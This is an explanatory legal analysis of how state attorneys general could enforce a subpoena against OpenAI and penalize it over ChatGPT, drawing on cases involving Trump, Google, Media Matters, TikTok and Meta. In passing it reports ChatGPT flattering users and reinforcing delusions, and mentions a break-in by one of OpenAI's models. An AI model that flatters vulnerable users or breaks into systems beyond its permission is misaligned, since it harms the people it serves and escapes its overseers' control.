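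Requests for one person's chats have had mixed results. In June 2026 a judge blocked a company from getting a former executive's ChatGPT records from OpenAI, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*. The executive had used ChatGPT in connection with the lawsuit between them, so the judge treated the records as protected legal work. That reasoning would not protect a teenager's questions to ChatGPT about self-harm.

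James could avoid much of this dispute by asking users for their chats. Users can download their own histories, and the act lets OpenAI release messages with a user's consent. A parent who complains to the attorney general's office might supply a child's entire history. People who complain are not typical users, though, so their chats can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

James could ask OpenAI to measure how common a problem is. For example, the company could count the conversations in which its software detected signs of suicidal thinking and report how often ChatGPT suggested a crisis line. James would not have to read anyone's messages, but she would need to know how the software recognizes such conversations. She would probably also want an outside expert to check a small anonymized sample, because a detector that missed half the cases would make the chatbot look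 safer than it was.

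## Enforcing the subpoena in court, or fighting it

If OpenAI refused to hand over its records, Letitia James would have to ask a New York judge to order it to comply. OpenAI would face serious penalties only if it disobeyed that order. News reports up to early December 2026 mention neither such a request nor an attempt by OpenAI to have a court cancel or narrow the June subpoena.

Lawyers call a demand like this "non-self-executing," and many states' investigative laws work the same way. But the recipient still has duties before a judge gets involved. In Texas, as Judge Harry Edwards explained in *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a company can refuse a demand and wait for the attorney general to go to court, but anyone who withholds or destroys records to avoid complying can be charged with a misdemeanor.

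### From refusal to contempt in New York

New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules lets either side go to court over a subpoena. A company that objects to an attorney general's subpoena first has to ask the attorney general to withdraw or change it. If that fails, the company can file a motion to quash under section 2304 in the state's Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name. It has to file promptly, normally before the deadline for producing the records. The judge can cancel the subpoena, remove parts of it, or let it stand with conditions, such as limits on who may read trade secrets.

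If the company doesn't comply, the attorney general can file a motion to compel under section 2308. Judges often decide this motion together with the company's motion to quash, because an attorney general usually answers a motion to quash by asking for an order to comply. A judge who finds that the law authorized the subpoena must order the company to obey it. A company that ignores the subpoena until then owes at most $50 in court costs and a $50 penalty, plus any damages its refusal caused, so a company with a plausible objection loses little money by waiting.

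Disobeying the judge's order is contempt of court. The state has to show that the order was clear, that the company knew about it and disobeyed it, and that this harmed the state's rights in the case. The judge can then fine the company until it complies. A witness who refuses to answer proper questions can go to jail until they answer.

James went through the whole procedure with Donald Trump. In December 2021 she subpoenaed documents from Trump and testimony from him and two of his children, for an investigation of how the Trump Organization valued its property. In January the Trumps moved to quash the demands for testimony. Justice Arthur Engoron ruled against them in February, and an appeals court agreed in May. Trump appeared in August, about eight months after the subpoena, and declined to answer nearly every question. OpenAI could probably delay for as long, although a company, unlike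 a person, has no right to withhold its records on the ground that they might incriminate it.

Trump's lawyers said they had found no documents to hand over but did not properly explain how they had searched. In April 2022 Engoron held Trump in contempt for this and fined him $10,000 a day. The fine reached $110,000 before the lawyers gave a fuller account, and an appeals court upheld it in 2023. A fine that size would matter little to OpenAI, but a judge can set a higher one for a richer company. A company whose records are spread across email, chat, test databases and model files could also easily describe its search too vaguely.

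### What James would have to show

The leading case is *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams*, which New York's highest court decided in 1988. Attorney General Robert Abrams was investigating whether brewers broke antitrust law by giving each distributor an exclusive territory, and the brewers asked the courts to quash his subpoenas. The court refused. It said an attorney general has to show authority for the inquiry, the relevance of the records, and some factual basis for investigating.

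All three requirements are easy to satisfy. New York courts presume that the attorney general is acting in good faith, and under *La Belle Creole v. Attorney-General* (1961), a judge should quash a subpoena only if the inquiry is plainly futile or the records are "utterly irrelevant" to any proper investigation. The factual basis can be well short of proof, but requiring one stops an attorney general from picking a company at random and reading its files in the hope of finding something.

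In the more recent Trump case, James had authority under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which may also be the law behind the OpenAI subpoena. Her factual basis was 2019 testimony to Congress by Trump's former lawyer, Michael Cohen, that Trump had inflated the value of his assets, along with financial records her staff had collected since. Trump argued that she was biased because she had promised during her election campaign to pursue him, but the courts still ordered him to testify. An attorney general's hostile statements apparently help a company little in New York's courts if the office also has real evidence.

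James would have little trouble passing this test against OpenAI. The company sells ChatGPT in New York, and the reported subjects of the subpoena all concern how it designs or markets the product. She could show a factual basis by citing the deaths described in the attorneys general's December 2025 letter and OpenAI's own account of the sycophantic update it withdrew in April 2025. A judge would be very unlikely to quash the whole subpoena.

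OpenAI would do better to attack particular requests. A judge might add a start date to a demand for every safety test the company has ever run, or require James to read sample records before asking for the rest. To win even these limits, OpenAI would need a sworn statement of what the search would cost. After the accusations in the copyright case, James would probably ask to question whoever signed it.

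### Suing the attorney general in federal court

A company can also sue the attorney general in federal court under section 1983, an 1871 civil rights law that lets people sue state officials who violate their constitutional rights. The usual claim is that the subpoena violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and, by extension, the freedom to join with others to promote a cause.

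Challenging the subpoena in federal court has seldom worked, though defense lawyers like this route because a federal judge may be more open to the company's objections and less familiar to the attorney general's office. Regulatory Oversight's *Methods for Challenging State Civil Investigative Demands* (2026), written by lawyers who defend companies, explained in February that federal courts generally would not hear these objections until a state judge had considered them. If the company lost before the state judge, that ruling could then bar it from raising the same objections in federal court.

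Google faced the first of these problems in Mississippi. In October 2014 the state's attorney general, Jim Hood, sent the company a 79-page subpoena with 69 written questions and 141 requests for documents, according to Judge Stephen Higginson's opinion in *Google, Incorporated v. Hood* (2016). Hood suspected that Google was breaking consumer-protection law by helping people find illegal drugs, pirated films and other unlawful material. One request, which had no start date, covered all documents about removing "dangerous" or illegal videos. In 2014 alone, Google removed or blocked more than 180 million videos for breaking its rules.

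Google gave Hood about 100,000 pages while the lawyers negotiated. On 17 December his office refused to narrow the subpoena, and two days later Google sued. It claimed the investigation violated the free speech rights of Google and its users, Google's protection against unreasonable searches, and a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. A federal judge blocked the subpoena and barred Hood from suing Google for making other people's content available.

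The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, reversed both orders without deciding whether the subpoena was lawful. Google would face no penalty unless a state court ordered it to comply, and it could raise all its objections in that court. The dispute was therefore not yet ready, or "ripe", for a federal court to decide. The judges also found the ban on lawsuits too vague, because nobody could yet tell what Hood might sue over.

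Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, did better with a different claim. In November 2023 it reported that X, Elon Musk's social network, had placed companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation four days later, on the same day X sued the group. He demanded the group's records about Musk's purchase of X, its sources of funding for reporting on X, and its messages to advertisers.

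Media Matters sued Paxton in Washington, D.C., where it is based, arguing that he was punishing it for the article. Its journalists swore that they had begun to censor their own work on political extremism. The federal appeals court there upheld an order blocking the demand. Judge Edwards wrote that government retaliation is itself a present injury, so the group did not have to wait for Paxton to go to a Texas court. Paxton had also weakened his own position by calling Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization" in a press release and by not disputing in court that the investigation was retaliatory. Courthouse News reported that one of the three judges, Karen Henderson, agreed with the result but did not think the investigation's chilling effect was enough to show harm.

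The court also held that Paxton could be sued in Washington, partly because he had sent a process server there to deliver his demand. An attorney general who sends a subpoena across state lines may therefore have to defend it in a court outside their own state.

### The Supreme Court and First Choice

On 29 April 2026, six weeks before James served OpenAI, the US Supreme Court made it easier for some recipients of state subpoenas to challenge them in federal court. The case began when Matthew Platkin, then New Jersey's attorney general and later one of the four organizers of the December 2025 letter to AI companies, suspected that First Choice Women's Resource Centers was misleading the public. First Choice is a religious charity that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. Platkin subpoenaed 28 categories of documents from it, including some that would identify most of its donors and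 where they worked.

In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, McDonnell (2026) writes that the state had received no complaints from the public about First Choice. McDonnell is a lawyer at Americans United for Life, an anti-abortion group that supported the charity in court. First Choice sued, claiming the demand was already scaring donors away. Two lower courts dismissed the case because no state judge had yet ordered the charity to hand anything over.

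All nine justices disagreed. Platkin had argued that his subpoena imposed no duty until a court enforced it. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that it "commanded" First Choice to produce the records and threatened the group with contempt, and that a reasonable donor would take this seriously. Platkin also pointed out that he had exempted people who gave through one particular website, and promised to keep the other names private. Gorsuch answered that burdening only some donors is still an injury, and that donors could still fear a leak or the attorney general's own staff despite the promise.

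Twenty states and the District of Columbia had urged the Court to rule the other way. They warned that companies would skip the usual negotiations and go straight to federal court, according to Sidley's *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options*. The Court answered that Congress wrote section 1983 to let people bring constitutional claims against state officials in federal court, and that they don't have to go to state court first.

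The ruling settled only whether First Choice could sue. The justices did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful, as King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) stressed. In June, First Choice went back to the trial court to ask for an order blocking the subpoena.

Two environmental groups in West Virginia soon benefited. The state's attorney general, JB McCuskey, another organizer of the December letter, had subpoenaed ten years of their records over their statements about climate change. On 29 October 2026 Judge Joseph Goodwin temporarily blocked him, according to Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026). Goodwin noted that the groups sold nothing relevant to the subpoenas and that McCuskey had identified "no consumer who was cheated". In November McCuskey agreed to withdraw the subpoenas, Johnson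 reported in *McCuskey withdraws subpoena in Rivers, 350 lawsuit* (2026).

### Whether OpenAI could use these rulings

OpenAI is in a much weaker position than the West Virginia groups. It sells subscriptions and advertising, and a state could easily name consumers who say that ChatGPT harmed them. James is also reportedly asking about the product, while McCuskey wanted to know how the groups had formed their opinions.

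Google lost the case that most closely matches OpenAI's situation, but the Supreme Court's decision in *First Choice* has since weakened the reasoning behind that loss. The Fifth Circuit relied partly on *Reisman v. Caplin*, a 1964 decision about tax summonses, and Gorsuch explained that the people suing in *Reisman* had complained only of harm they might suffer later. The client alert *Supreme Court Unanimously Limits State AGs' Subpoena Power Over Donor Information* (2026) points out that *First Choice* may also undercut *Twitter v. Paxton*, in which the federal appeals court for California, OpenAI's home state, held that Twitter had sued Paxton too early. OpenAI would still need evidence that the subpoena was already interfering with someone's speech or association. First Choice had sworn statements from donors, while neither side in Google's case called a witness at the hearing.

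Neither the cost of searching millions of emails nor the risk of exposing a trade secret is that kind of injury, though a state judge could consider both.

To rely on the *Media Matters* ruling, OpenAI would have to show that James was retaliating against something it had said. She made no announcement when she served the subpoena, so OpenAI has no press release to cite as evidence. Steve Marshall's harsher announcement in Alabama gives OpenAI more evidence, but he was reacting to a break-in by one of its models, which is not protected speech.

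OpenAI would have a better argument against a few kinds of request. James would invite a challenge if she demanded the names of donors to OpenAI's nonprofit parent or the company's private discussions with trade groups about opposing state AI laws. Press reports mention neither demand. Marshall did ask for the name of every employee who had raised a safety concern about testing. OpenAI could argue that handing over the list would discourage people from speaking up, but an attorney general would reply that investigators need to find those witnesses.

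OpenAI's strongest objection would probably be to requests for users' conversations. In *Amazon v. Lay* (2010), North Carolina's tax department wanted to know who in the state had bought what from Amazon, including books and films. A federal judge ruled that the First Amendment protected customers from having to reveal their names together with the titles they had bought. Like Amazon, OpenAI would be a company defending its customers' rights, and people tell ChatGPT much more than a list of books would reveal. But the argument would not work against a request for anonymous statistics, and it would be weak if the users had agreed to share their chats.

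OpenAI says it is cooperating, but that doesn't rule out a court challenge, since Google was cooperating until two days before it went to court. Still, a company that asks a judge for urgent protection after months of friendly negotiation has to explain what changed. The *First Choice* ruling may be more useful to OpenAI in negotiations than in court, since King & Spalding expects companies to use it to narrow requests and obtain stronger confidentiality terms.

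Timing would also matter, because federal judges usually stay out of a dispute once a state has started certain kinds of enforcement case in its own courts. Trump sued James in federal court in December 2021, and a judge dismissed the suit because James had been enforcing subpoenas in state court since 2020. OpenAI would therefore want to sue before James filed a motion to compel, and James would want to file first if she expected a lawsuit. Suing first might not be enough in New York, where a federal judge held in 2007 that merely issuing an attorney general's subpoena starts a state proceeding, although Higginson rejected that view in the Google case.

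### Tennessee's fight with TikTok

Enforcing a demand can take a long time even when the company has not openly refused it, as the states' investigation of TikTok shows. A bipartisan group began investigating in March 2022 whether TikTok was breaking consumer-protection laws by harming young people's mental health. The states initially named eight leaders, including California, New Jersey and Tennessee. By the time of the court fight, DeSoto County News reported that Colorado and Tennessee led the inquiry, so the leadership may have changed.

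Tennessee served its own demand, called a request for information, on 2 March 2022, according to The Star News Network's *Tennessee AG Files Motion Seeking Intervention to Address TikTok's Failure to Preserve* (2024). TikTok's employees communicated mainly through Lark, an internal messaging service. TikTok handed over some Lark messages, but in a form that made them "nearly incomprehensible", according to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti Files Motion to Compel TikTok's Compliance*. Investigators could not easily question witnesses about such messages.

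Nearly a year after the state's first request, TikTok's lawyers confirmed that the company had left on a feature that let employees mark messages for deletion within seven days or less, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office.

In March 2023 Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, asked a court in Nashville to order TikTok to produce the messages in a usable form. He also asked for regular hearings to check TikTok's progress and for a company representative to answer questions under oath about how it kept its records. State AG Report's *TikTok's Internal Instant Messages Subject of AG Requests in Ongoing Multistate Investigation* reported that 46 attorneys general supported him in a brief. They argued that the whole multistate investigation needed the messages. Tennessee could enforce only its own demand, but the brief showed the judge that dozens of other states depended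 on the result.

TikTok and the state resolved the motion by agreeing to an order, which the court entered on 17 April. In September Skrmetti returned to court, complaining that TikTok had violated the order by sending a witness who couldn't explain what employees had deleted or whether anyone could restore it, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Tennessee Attorney General Files Motion to Compel TikTok to Comply*. The court then issued a second order.

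Skrmetti filed a third motion in October 2024, 31 months after the original request. He now wanted executives' text messages, unredacted copies of documents, and the records of TikTok's own investigation into the lost evidence. He also asked for a $1,000 penalty, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's motion. Twenty-two states urged the court to enforce its earlier orders, according to Barnabi's *Twenty-two State AGs demand Tennessee court enforce orders*.

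A $1,000 penalty would be trivial for TikTok. In *TikTok faces 'significant consequences' for failure to cooperate with US states*, Skrmetti had earlier described a more serious risk to MLex, a legal news service. If a court finds that a company destroyed evidence, he said, it can tell the jury to assume that the missing records would have supported the state. If a court found that OpenAI had destroyed test results, that assumption could hurt the company more at trial than the results themselves would have.

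Other states sued TikTok without waiting for Tennessee to finish. On 8 October 2024, the day Skrmetti publicized his third motion, 13 states and the District of Columbia each filed suit in their own courts. California and New York led the effort, and Tennessee was not among the 14. Several other states had already sued separately. The investigation had evidently produced enough evidence for states to sue without all the Lark messages.

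Some of that evidence soon became public by accident. Kentucky had blacked out TikTok's confidential material in its complaint, but reporters could copy and read the hidden text. It described internal research on how many videos a person had to watch to form a habit, and it included figures showing that a tool for limiting screen time barely reduced it.

### Signs of a dispute, and what each side could lose

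The earliest signs of a court fight would probably be private. James's office might refuse in writing to narrow a request or extend a deadline, as Hood's did just before Google sued. Before asking about ChatGPT, investigators might question OpenAI's employees under oath about how the company stores and deletes its records. In public, OpenAI might stop talking about constructive engagement and start calling the subpoena too broad. If it publishes a prospectus for its stock offering, a warning that it may challenge an attorney general's demand would be another sign.

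A court filing would be harder to miss. Lawyers usually attach the disputed subpoena to a motion, so the public could read James's requests for the first time, unless the judge sealed them. If other states filed a supporting brief, as they did in Tennessee, it would give the first official list of attorneys general backing the inquiry, though some of them might not be members of the coalition.

If James went to court, she would risk a ruling that limited her subpoena, and other AI companies could cite that ruling against later subpoenas. She would also have to explain why she suspected OpenAI, which would show its lawyers part of her case. If OpenAI sued her under section 1983 and won, the state might have to pay its legal fees, though the Supreme Court held in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) that winning a preliminary injunction alone doesn't entitle a party to fees. A defeat in New York would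 not end the investigation, because Colorado or any other member could issue a subpoena under its own law.

OpenAI also has reasons to avoid a fight. If it defeated one subpoena, it might receive several more and have to contest each in a different state. A public dispute over hidden safety records would also come at a bad time, because the company is trying to sell shares. And if James already had enough evidence, she could drop the subpoena dispute and file a lawsuit. OpenAI would then have to answer a formal accusation, and she could demand most of the same records under the court's rules.

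## Proving a violation and calculating the penalty

To win a penalty from OpenAI, a state would have to prove that the company deceived people or treated them unfairly, and show how many times it did so. The count can matter more than anything else in the case. In 2026, two New Mexico juries found that Meta had broken the same consumer-protection law, but one found 75,000 violations and the other almost 44 million, largely because they counted differently.

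### The elements of deception and unfairness

To prove deception in most states, the state must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable person and was material, meaning that it could affect what people do. The state usually doesn't have to prove that any customer believed the claim or lost money because of it. States differ on what the company must have known. California can penalize an honest mistake, Colorado generally has to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, and New Mexico allows penalties only for willful violations.

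To prove unfairness, a state must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that people can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. California's courts, however, have used several versions of this test.

### Untrue safety claims

A state would start with OpenAI's exact words. The claim "ChatGPT is safe" may be too vague, because courts let companies praise their products in general terms, which lawyers call puffery. A claim that ChatGPT refers people who mention suicide to a crisis line is much easier to test. If OpenAI's records showed that the chatbot often failed to make these referrals, the claim would be misleading, and most parents would consider it material.

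The dates of OpenAI's claims would also matter. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A state could look for earlier claims that left this out, and for documents showing when the company first knew. For later claims, OpenAI could answer that it had disclosed the problem on its blog, although few 14-year-olds would have read it there.

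The same facts could support an unfairness claim. Parents who trusted a false assurance could not reasonably have avoided the danger, and a false assurance has no benefits to weigh against the injury.

### Design that exploits vulnerable users

Unfairness is a better theory than deception when OpenAI made no claim about the feature in question. A state alleging deception would have to argue that the company should have warned people that ChatGPT tended to flatter them.

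The state would first need evidence of injury. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The estimate shows how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT harmed them, since some people turn to a chatbot because they are already suicidal. Chat logs in which ChatGPT encouraged a delusion or discouraged someone from getting help would be better evidence.

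It is easier to prove that users couldn't reasonably have avoided the harm. A person who believes a delusion can't be expected to notice that a chatbot is reinforcing it, and a lonely teenager may mistake flattery for friendship.

The two sides would probably argue most about benefits, since many people like a warm chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model in August 2025, users complained so much that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI could cite the complaints as proof that people valued the product, while a state could use them to show that some users had come to depend on it. A state could also argue that OpenAI evidently had a safer alternative, because it had withdrawn an especially sycophantic update that April.

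### Misuse of health data

Federal medical privacy rules mainly cover doctors, hospitals and insurers, so they seldom apply to what people type into ChatGPT. A state would rely on OpenAI's own promises. When the company launched a health feature in January 2026, for example, it said it would not train its foundation models on conversations there. If it trained on them anyway, the state would have a simple deception case, because the promise was specific, false and about something people care about. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission used this theory against BetterHelp, an online counseling service, which agreed to pay $7.8 million over accusations that it had shared health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private.

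In an unfairness claim, the injury is the exposure itself, since people can lose a job or a relationship when others learn of an illness. Users can hardly avoid tracking code they can't see. OpenAI would answer that users accepted its privacy policy, as it has argued in the private suit over tracking code. A judge would probably ask whether a reasonable person would have learned of the sharing from that policy or believed a more prominent promise instead.

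### New Mexico's case against Meta

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023. The New Mexico Department of Justice's briefing on the case, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, says Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children despite repeated warnings from employees and outside experts. Torrez also argued that Meta had designed the platforms in ways that exposed children to sexual predators and encouraged compulsive use. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that his investigators had created Facebook and Instagram profiles to pose as children.

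The deception claim depended on the difference between what Meta said publicly and what its employees wrote internally. The evidence appears in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In a 2019 study of inappropriate contact with children on Instagram, Meta found that 26% of the accounts it recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In 2020 an employee wrote that a feature suggesting new contacts was responsible for 80% of prohibited connections between adults and minors. A 2018 internal report described autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like".

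Meta pointed to its regular public reports on harmful content. But an expert witness for the state, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that these measured what Meta's systems could detect, not what users experienced. The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, also found the reports hard to reach, with no direct link from Meta's home page. Under this reasoning, a technically accurate disclosure may not correct a misleading impression if few people will find it.

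After a trial of nearly seven weeks, the jury decided in March 2026 that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had used "unconscionable" practices that exploited children's inexperience, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Biedscheid told the jurors to count violations by estimating how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. The jury settled on 37,500 and applied that number to both claims, which doubled the penalty, MLex reported. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the 75,000 violations came to $375 million.

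The state had asked for about $2.1 billion. According to Quartz, it based this on 208,000 monthly teenage users, a figure it said Meta had supplied. Multiplying 208,000 by $5,000 and by two claims gives $2.08 billion. The jury's 37,500 is about 18% of 208,000. An internal Meta presentation had found that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use. The jurors may have borrowed that percentage, or the match could be a coincidence. One juror said only that 37,500 was an estimate of how many teenagers Meta may have affected.

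The $567 million that Biedscheid added in August came from a different claim. After a second trial, held without a jury, he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a factory that a court could order to stop polluting but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and treated the harm to children as the pollution.

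The money goes into a fund to repair the harm, though *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026) calls it a fine. The fund provides $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening, and the rest pays for prevention, referrals and administration. The state wanted the fund to cover 15 years, but Biedscheid allowed five and reduced the sum further because other social media companies had contributed to the problem.

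He also needed much more evidence of harm than the jury did. A state expert, Zachary Ward, estimated from survey data that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies had not established causation, but Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive. A state seeking a similar fund from OpenAI would find such harm harder to prove, because researchers have had far less time to study how chatbots affect a whole population.

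Meta said in March that it planned to appeal, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026). News reports up to early December mention no appellate ruling on the verdict or the August judgment. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) describes an appeal in a separate case in Los Angeles. If Meta appeals the August order and posts a bond, the five-year period for its required changes will pause until the appeal ends.

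### The maximum penalties, and a worked example

The three states that news outlets have linked to the leadership of the OpenAI coalition set very different maximums:

| State | Maximum per violation | If the victim is older |
|---|---|---|
| New York | $5,000 | Up to $10,000 more for people aged 65 and over |
| California | $2,500 under its unfair-competition law, and another $2,500 under its false-advertising law | Up to $2,500 more for senior citizens |
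| Colorado | $20,000 | Up to $50,000 in total for people aged 60 and over |

New York's figure comes from section 350-d of the General Business Law. Section 63(12) of the Executive Law has no penalty per violation, but it lets the attorney general recover money that a company took from customers or earned through fraud.

Suppose OpenAI showed one deceptive safety claim to 100,000 minors in each state, and each of them saw it in ten conversations. The table uses only one of California's two laws. Its last row applies the share of teenagers that the New Mexico jury counted, 18%, on the theory that only some of the minors would have stayed away if they had known the truth.

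| What counts as a violation | New York | California | Colorado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement | $5,000 | $2,500 | $20,000 | $27,500 |
| Each user who saw it | $500 million | $250 million | $2 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Each conversation in which it appeared | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $20 billion | $27.5 billion |
| Each user who would have stayed away | $90 million | $45 million | $360 million | $495 million |

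Counting by user is the most likely method in California and Colorado. California's highest court held in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973) that the number of violations depends on how many people heard the misrepresentations, not how many separate misrepresentations the company made. Colorado's statute counts each consumer or transaction separately. A state might argue that every conversation is a transaction, but a judge could easily doubt that when the user paid nothing. New York's statute doesn't define a violation, which leaves more to the judge.

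The state would also have to show who saw the claim. It might find this in OpenAI's logs if the claim appeared inside ChatGPT, but it would have to guess how many people saw a claim made in a press release or podcast interview.

### Why courts may award far less

The way a jury counts violations can greatly increase their number, as it did in New Mexico's other case against Meta. Torrez's office accused Meta of misleading Facebook users about who could see their data and how the company handled hate speech and misinformation. In September 2026, jurors found 26 of 29 statements misleading. They multiplied the number of misleading statements by the potential audience in New Mexico to get more than 43 million violations, according to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026).

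That works out to about 1.7 million people for each statement, although New Mexico had only 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020. The jury must have counted many people who rarely or never used Facebook. Meta's lawyer argued that the state presented no proof that any particular New Mexican saw or relied on the statements.

At $5,000 each, the maximum was about $219.5 billion. According to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, the judge in that case, Francis Mathew, reduced it in October to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The same percentage cut would reduce the $2.75 billion in the example to about $313 million.

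Even the reduced penalty may not survive an appeal. Meta says it is confident of winning, and several law professors told Knauth and Novak Jones that it had good arguments. Peter Ormerod of Villanova University thought the weakest point was counting people without proof they had seen a statement. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University asked, "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law was more cautious, because the statute does allow a penalty for each willful violation. Torrez expects an appeal to take three or four years, with interest accruing at 15% a year.

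Judges can usually choose any amount up to the maximum. They consider how serious the conduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and how much the company can afford. In a California case over pelvic mesh implants, a judge charged Johnson & Johnson $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, for a total of $344 million. An appeals court lowered the total to $302 million in 2022 because the state had not proved what salespeople had told doctors in conversation.

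The US Constitution also prohibits excessive fines. In August 2025 a New York appeals court relied on that rule to throw out a penalty of about half a billion dollars that Letitia James had won against Donald Trump and his company under section 63(12). That case involved the return of profits rather than a count of violations, but James's lawyers would have to consider it before asking for billions from OpenAI.

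OpenAI can't assume the penalty will be small. Meta settled privacy cases with 46 states and two territories for a total of $459 million before New Mexico alone won $25 billion from it. A company that refuses to settle risks having a jury count violations the way New Mexico's did in September.

### ChatGPT's answers as protected speech

Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a repost of an article from the newsletter Platformer, predicts that OpenAI will argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers. That argument would do little against a deception claim, because the state would be penalizing what OpenAI said about ChatGPT, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. It would matter more if a state claimed that the answers themselves were unfair to vulnerable people.

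In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, wrote in a suit against Character Technologies that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The plaintiff was the mother of the 14-year-old in Florida whose suicide the attorneys general described in their December 2025 letter. Conway let most of the claims proceed, including one for unfair and deceptive practices. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

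Also in May 2025, OpenAI won a defamation suit in Georgia brought by Mark Walters, a radio host, after ChatGPT invented an accusation that he had embezzled money. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because the company warned users that the chatbot could make mistakes, so a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI could use that reasoning against a claim that it oversold ChatGPT's accuracy. It would be less useful in a case about sycophancy, because a warning about factual errors doesn't cover the possibility that the chatbot will agree with users to please them.

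Biedscheid's August judgment also ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized conversations with its chatbots. Meta had complained that people were not using the chatbots as it intended, and Biedscheid answered that mischievous or malicious use was to be expected. That reasoning helps a state if OpenAI blames misuse. But he imposed the ban without discussing whether it restricts speech, which makes the ban an obvious target on appeal. Elsewhere in the judgment, he refused to restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or recommendation algorithms, partly because of the First Amendment.

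### Section 230

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which Google invoked in Mississippi, shields websites from liability only for what other people post. Torrez avoided the law by suing over Meta's own statements and design. Biedscheid agreed that the law did not apply, because the state blamed features such as notifications rather than users' posts.

OpenAI's position is weaker than Meta's because ChatGPT writes the answers itself. The company could argue that the model learned from other people's text and that users supply the prompts, but a newspaper that learns from its sources still publishes its own articles. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the two members of Congress who wrote section 230, have said they don't think it covers generative AI. A court might treat ChatGPT differently when it only quotes a web page. Section 230 would be irrelevant to a claim about OpenAI's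 advertising or its handling of health data.

### Doubtful causation

In November 2025, OpenAI argued in court that it did not cause the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California whose suicide the December letter described. Responding to a suit by his parents, the company said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

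A state seeking penalties for deception can largely avoid this dispute, because it has to prove that a claim was misleading but doesn't have to prove an injury. New Mexico's jurors, for example, had to decide whether better information would have kept teenagers off the platforms, not whether Instagram had made any particular teenager depressed.

Causation matters much more for unfairness claims, compensation and public nuisance claims. For these, a state could use two of Biedscheid's conclusions, that a cause doesn't have to be the only one and that a company is responsible for making an existing vulnerability worse. Both rules are old and would apply to a person who was already in crisis. The state would still have to show that ChatGPT made things worse, and a log of it suggesting 100 times that the person get help would give a jury some reason to doubt that.

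### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as voice mode, and get an alert if OpenAI's system and reviewers detect signs that the teenager may be in danger. The controls work only if the teenager accepts the link and uses that account.

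In January 2026 OpenAI began using age prediction more widely. Its software estimates a user's age from signals such as the time of day they are active, how long the account has existed and the age they gave. If the software flags a user as possibly under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Adults flagged by mistake can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. In August the company added ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter safeguards and parental controls. It has also added reminders to take a break.

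These measures could make it harder to prove that OpenAI acted willfully, give a judge a reason to reduce the penalty, and remove the need for an injunction. But they can't make an earlier claim true. If OpenAI told parents in 2024 that ChatGPT had adequate protection for teenagers, a state could ask why it needed so much more a year later. Courts usually don't allow later repairs as evidence that a product was defective, but a state could instead rely on internal warnings from before the changes.

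Biedscheid found that Meta had made "significant improvements" during the lawsuit. He still ruled against the company and barred it for five years from weakening those improvements.

OpenAI may also have to defend its claims about safeguards. The company told reporters in October that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". A judge might dismiss "industry-leading" as puffery, but a claim that ChatGPT detects minors or alerts parents is specific. If the software missed a large share of teenagers and OpenAI knew it, the states could base another deception case on that claim.

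### Whether federal law could block a state's case

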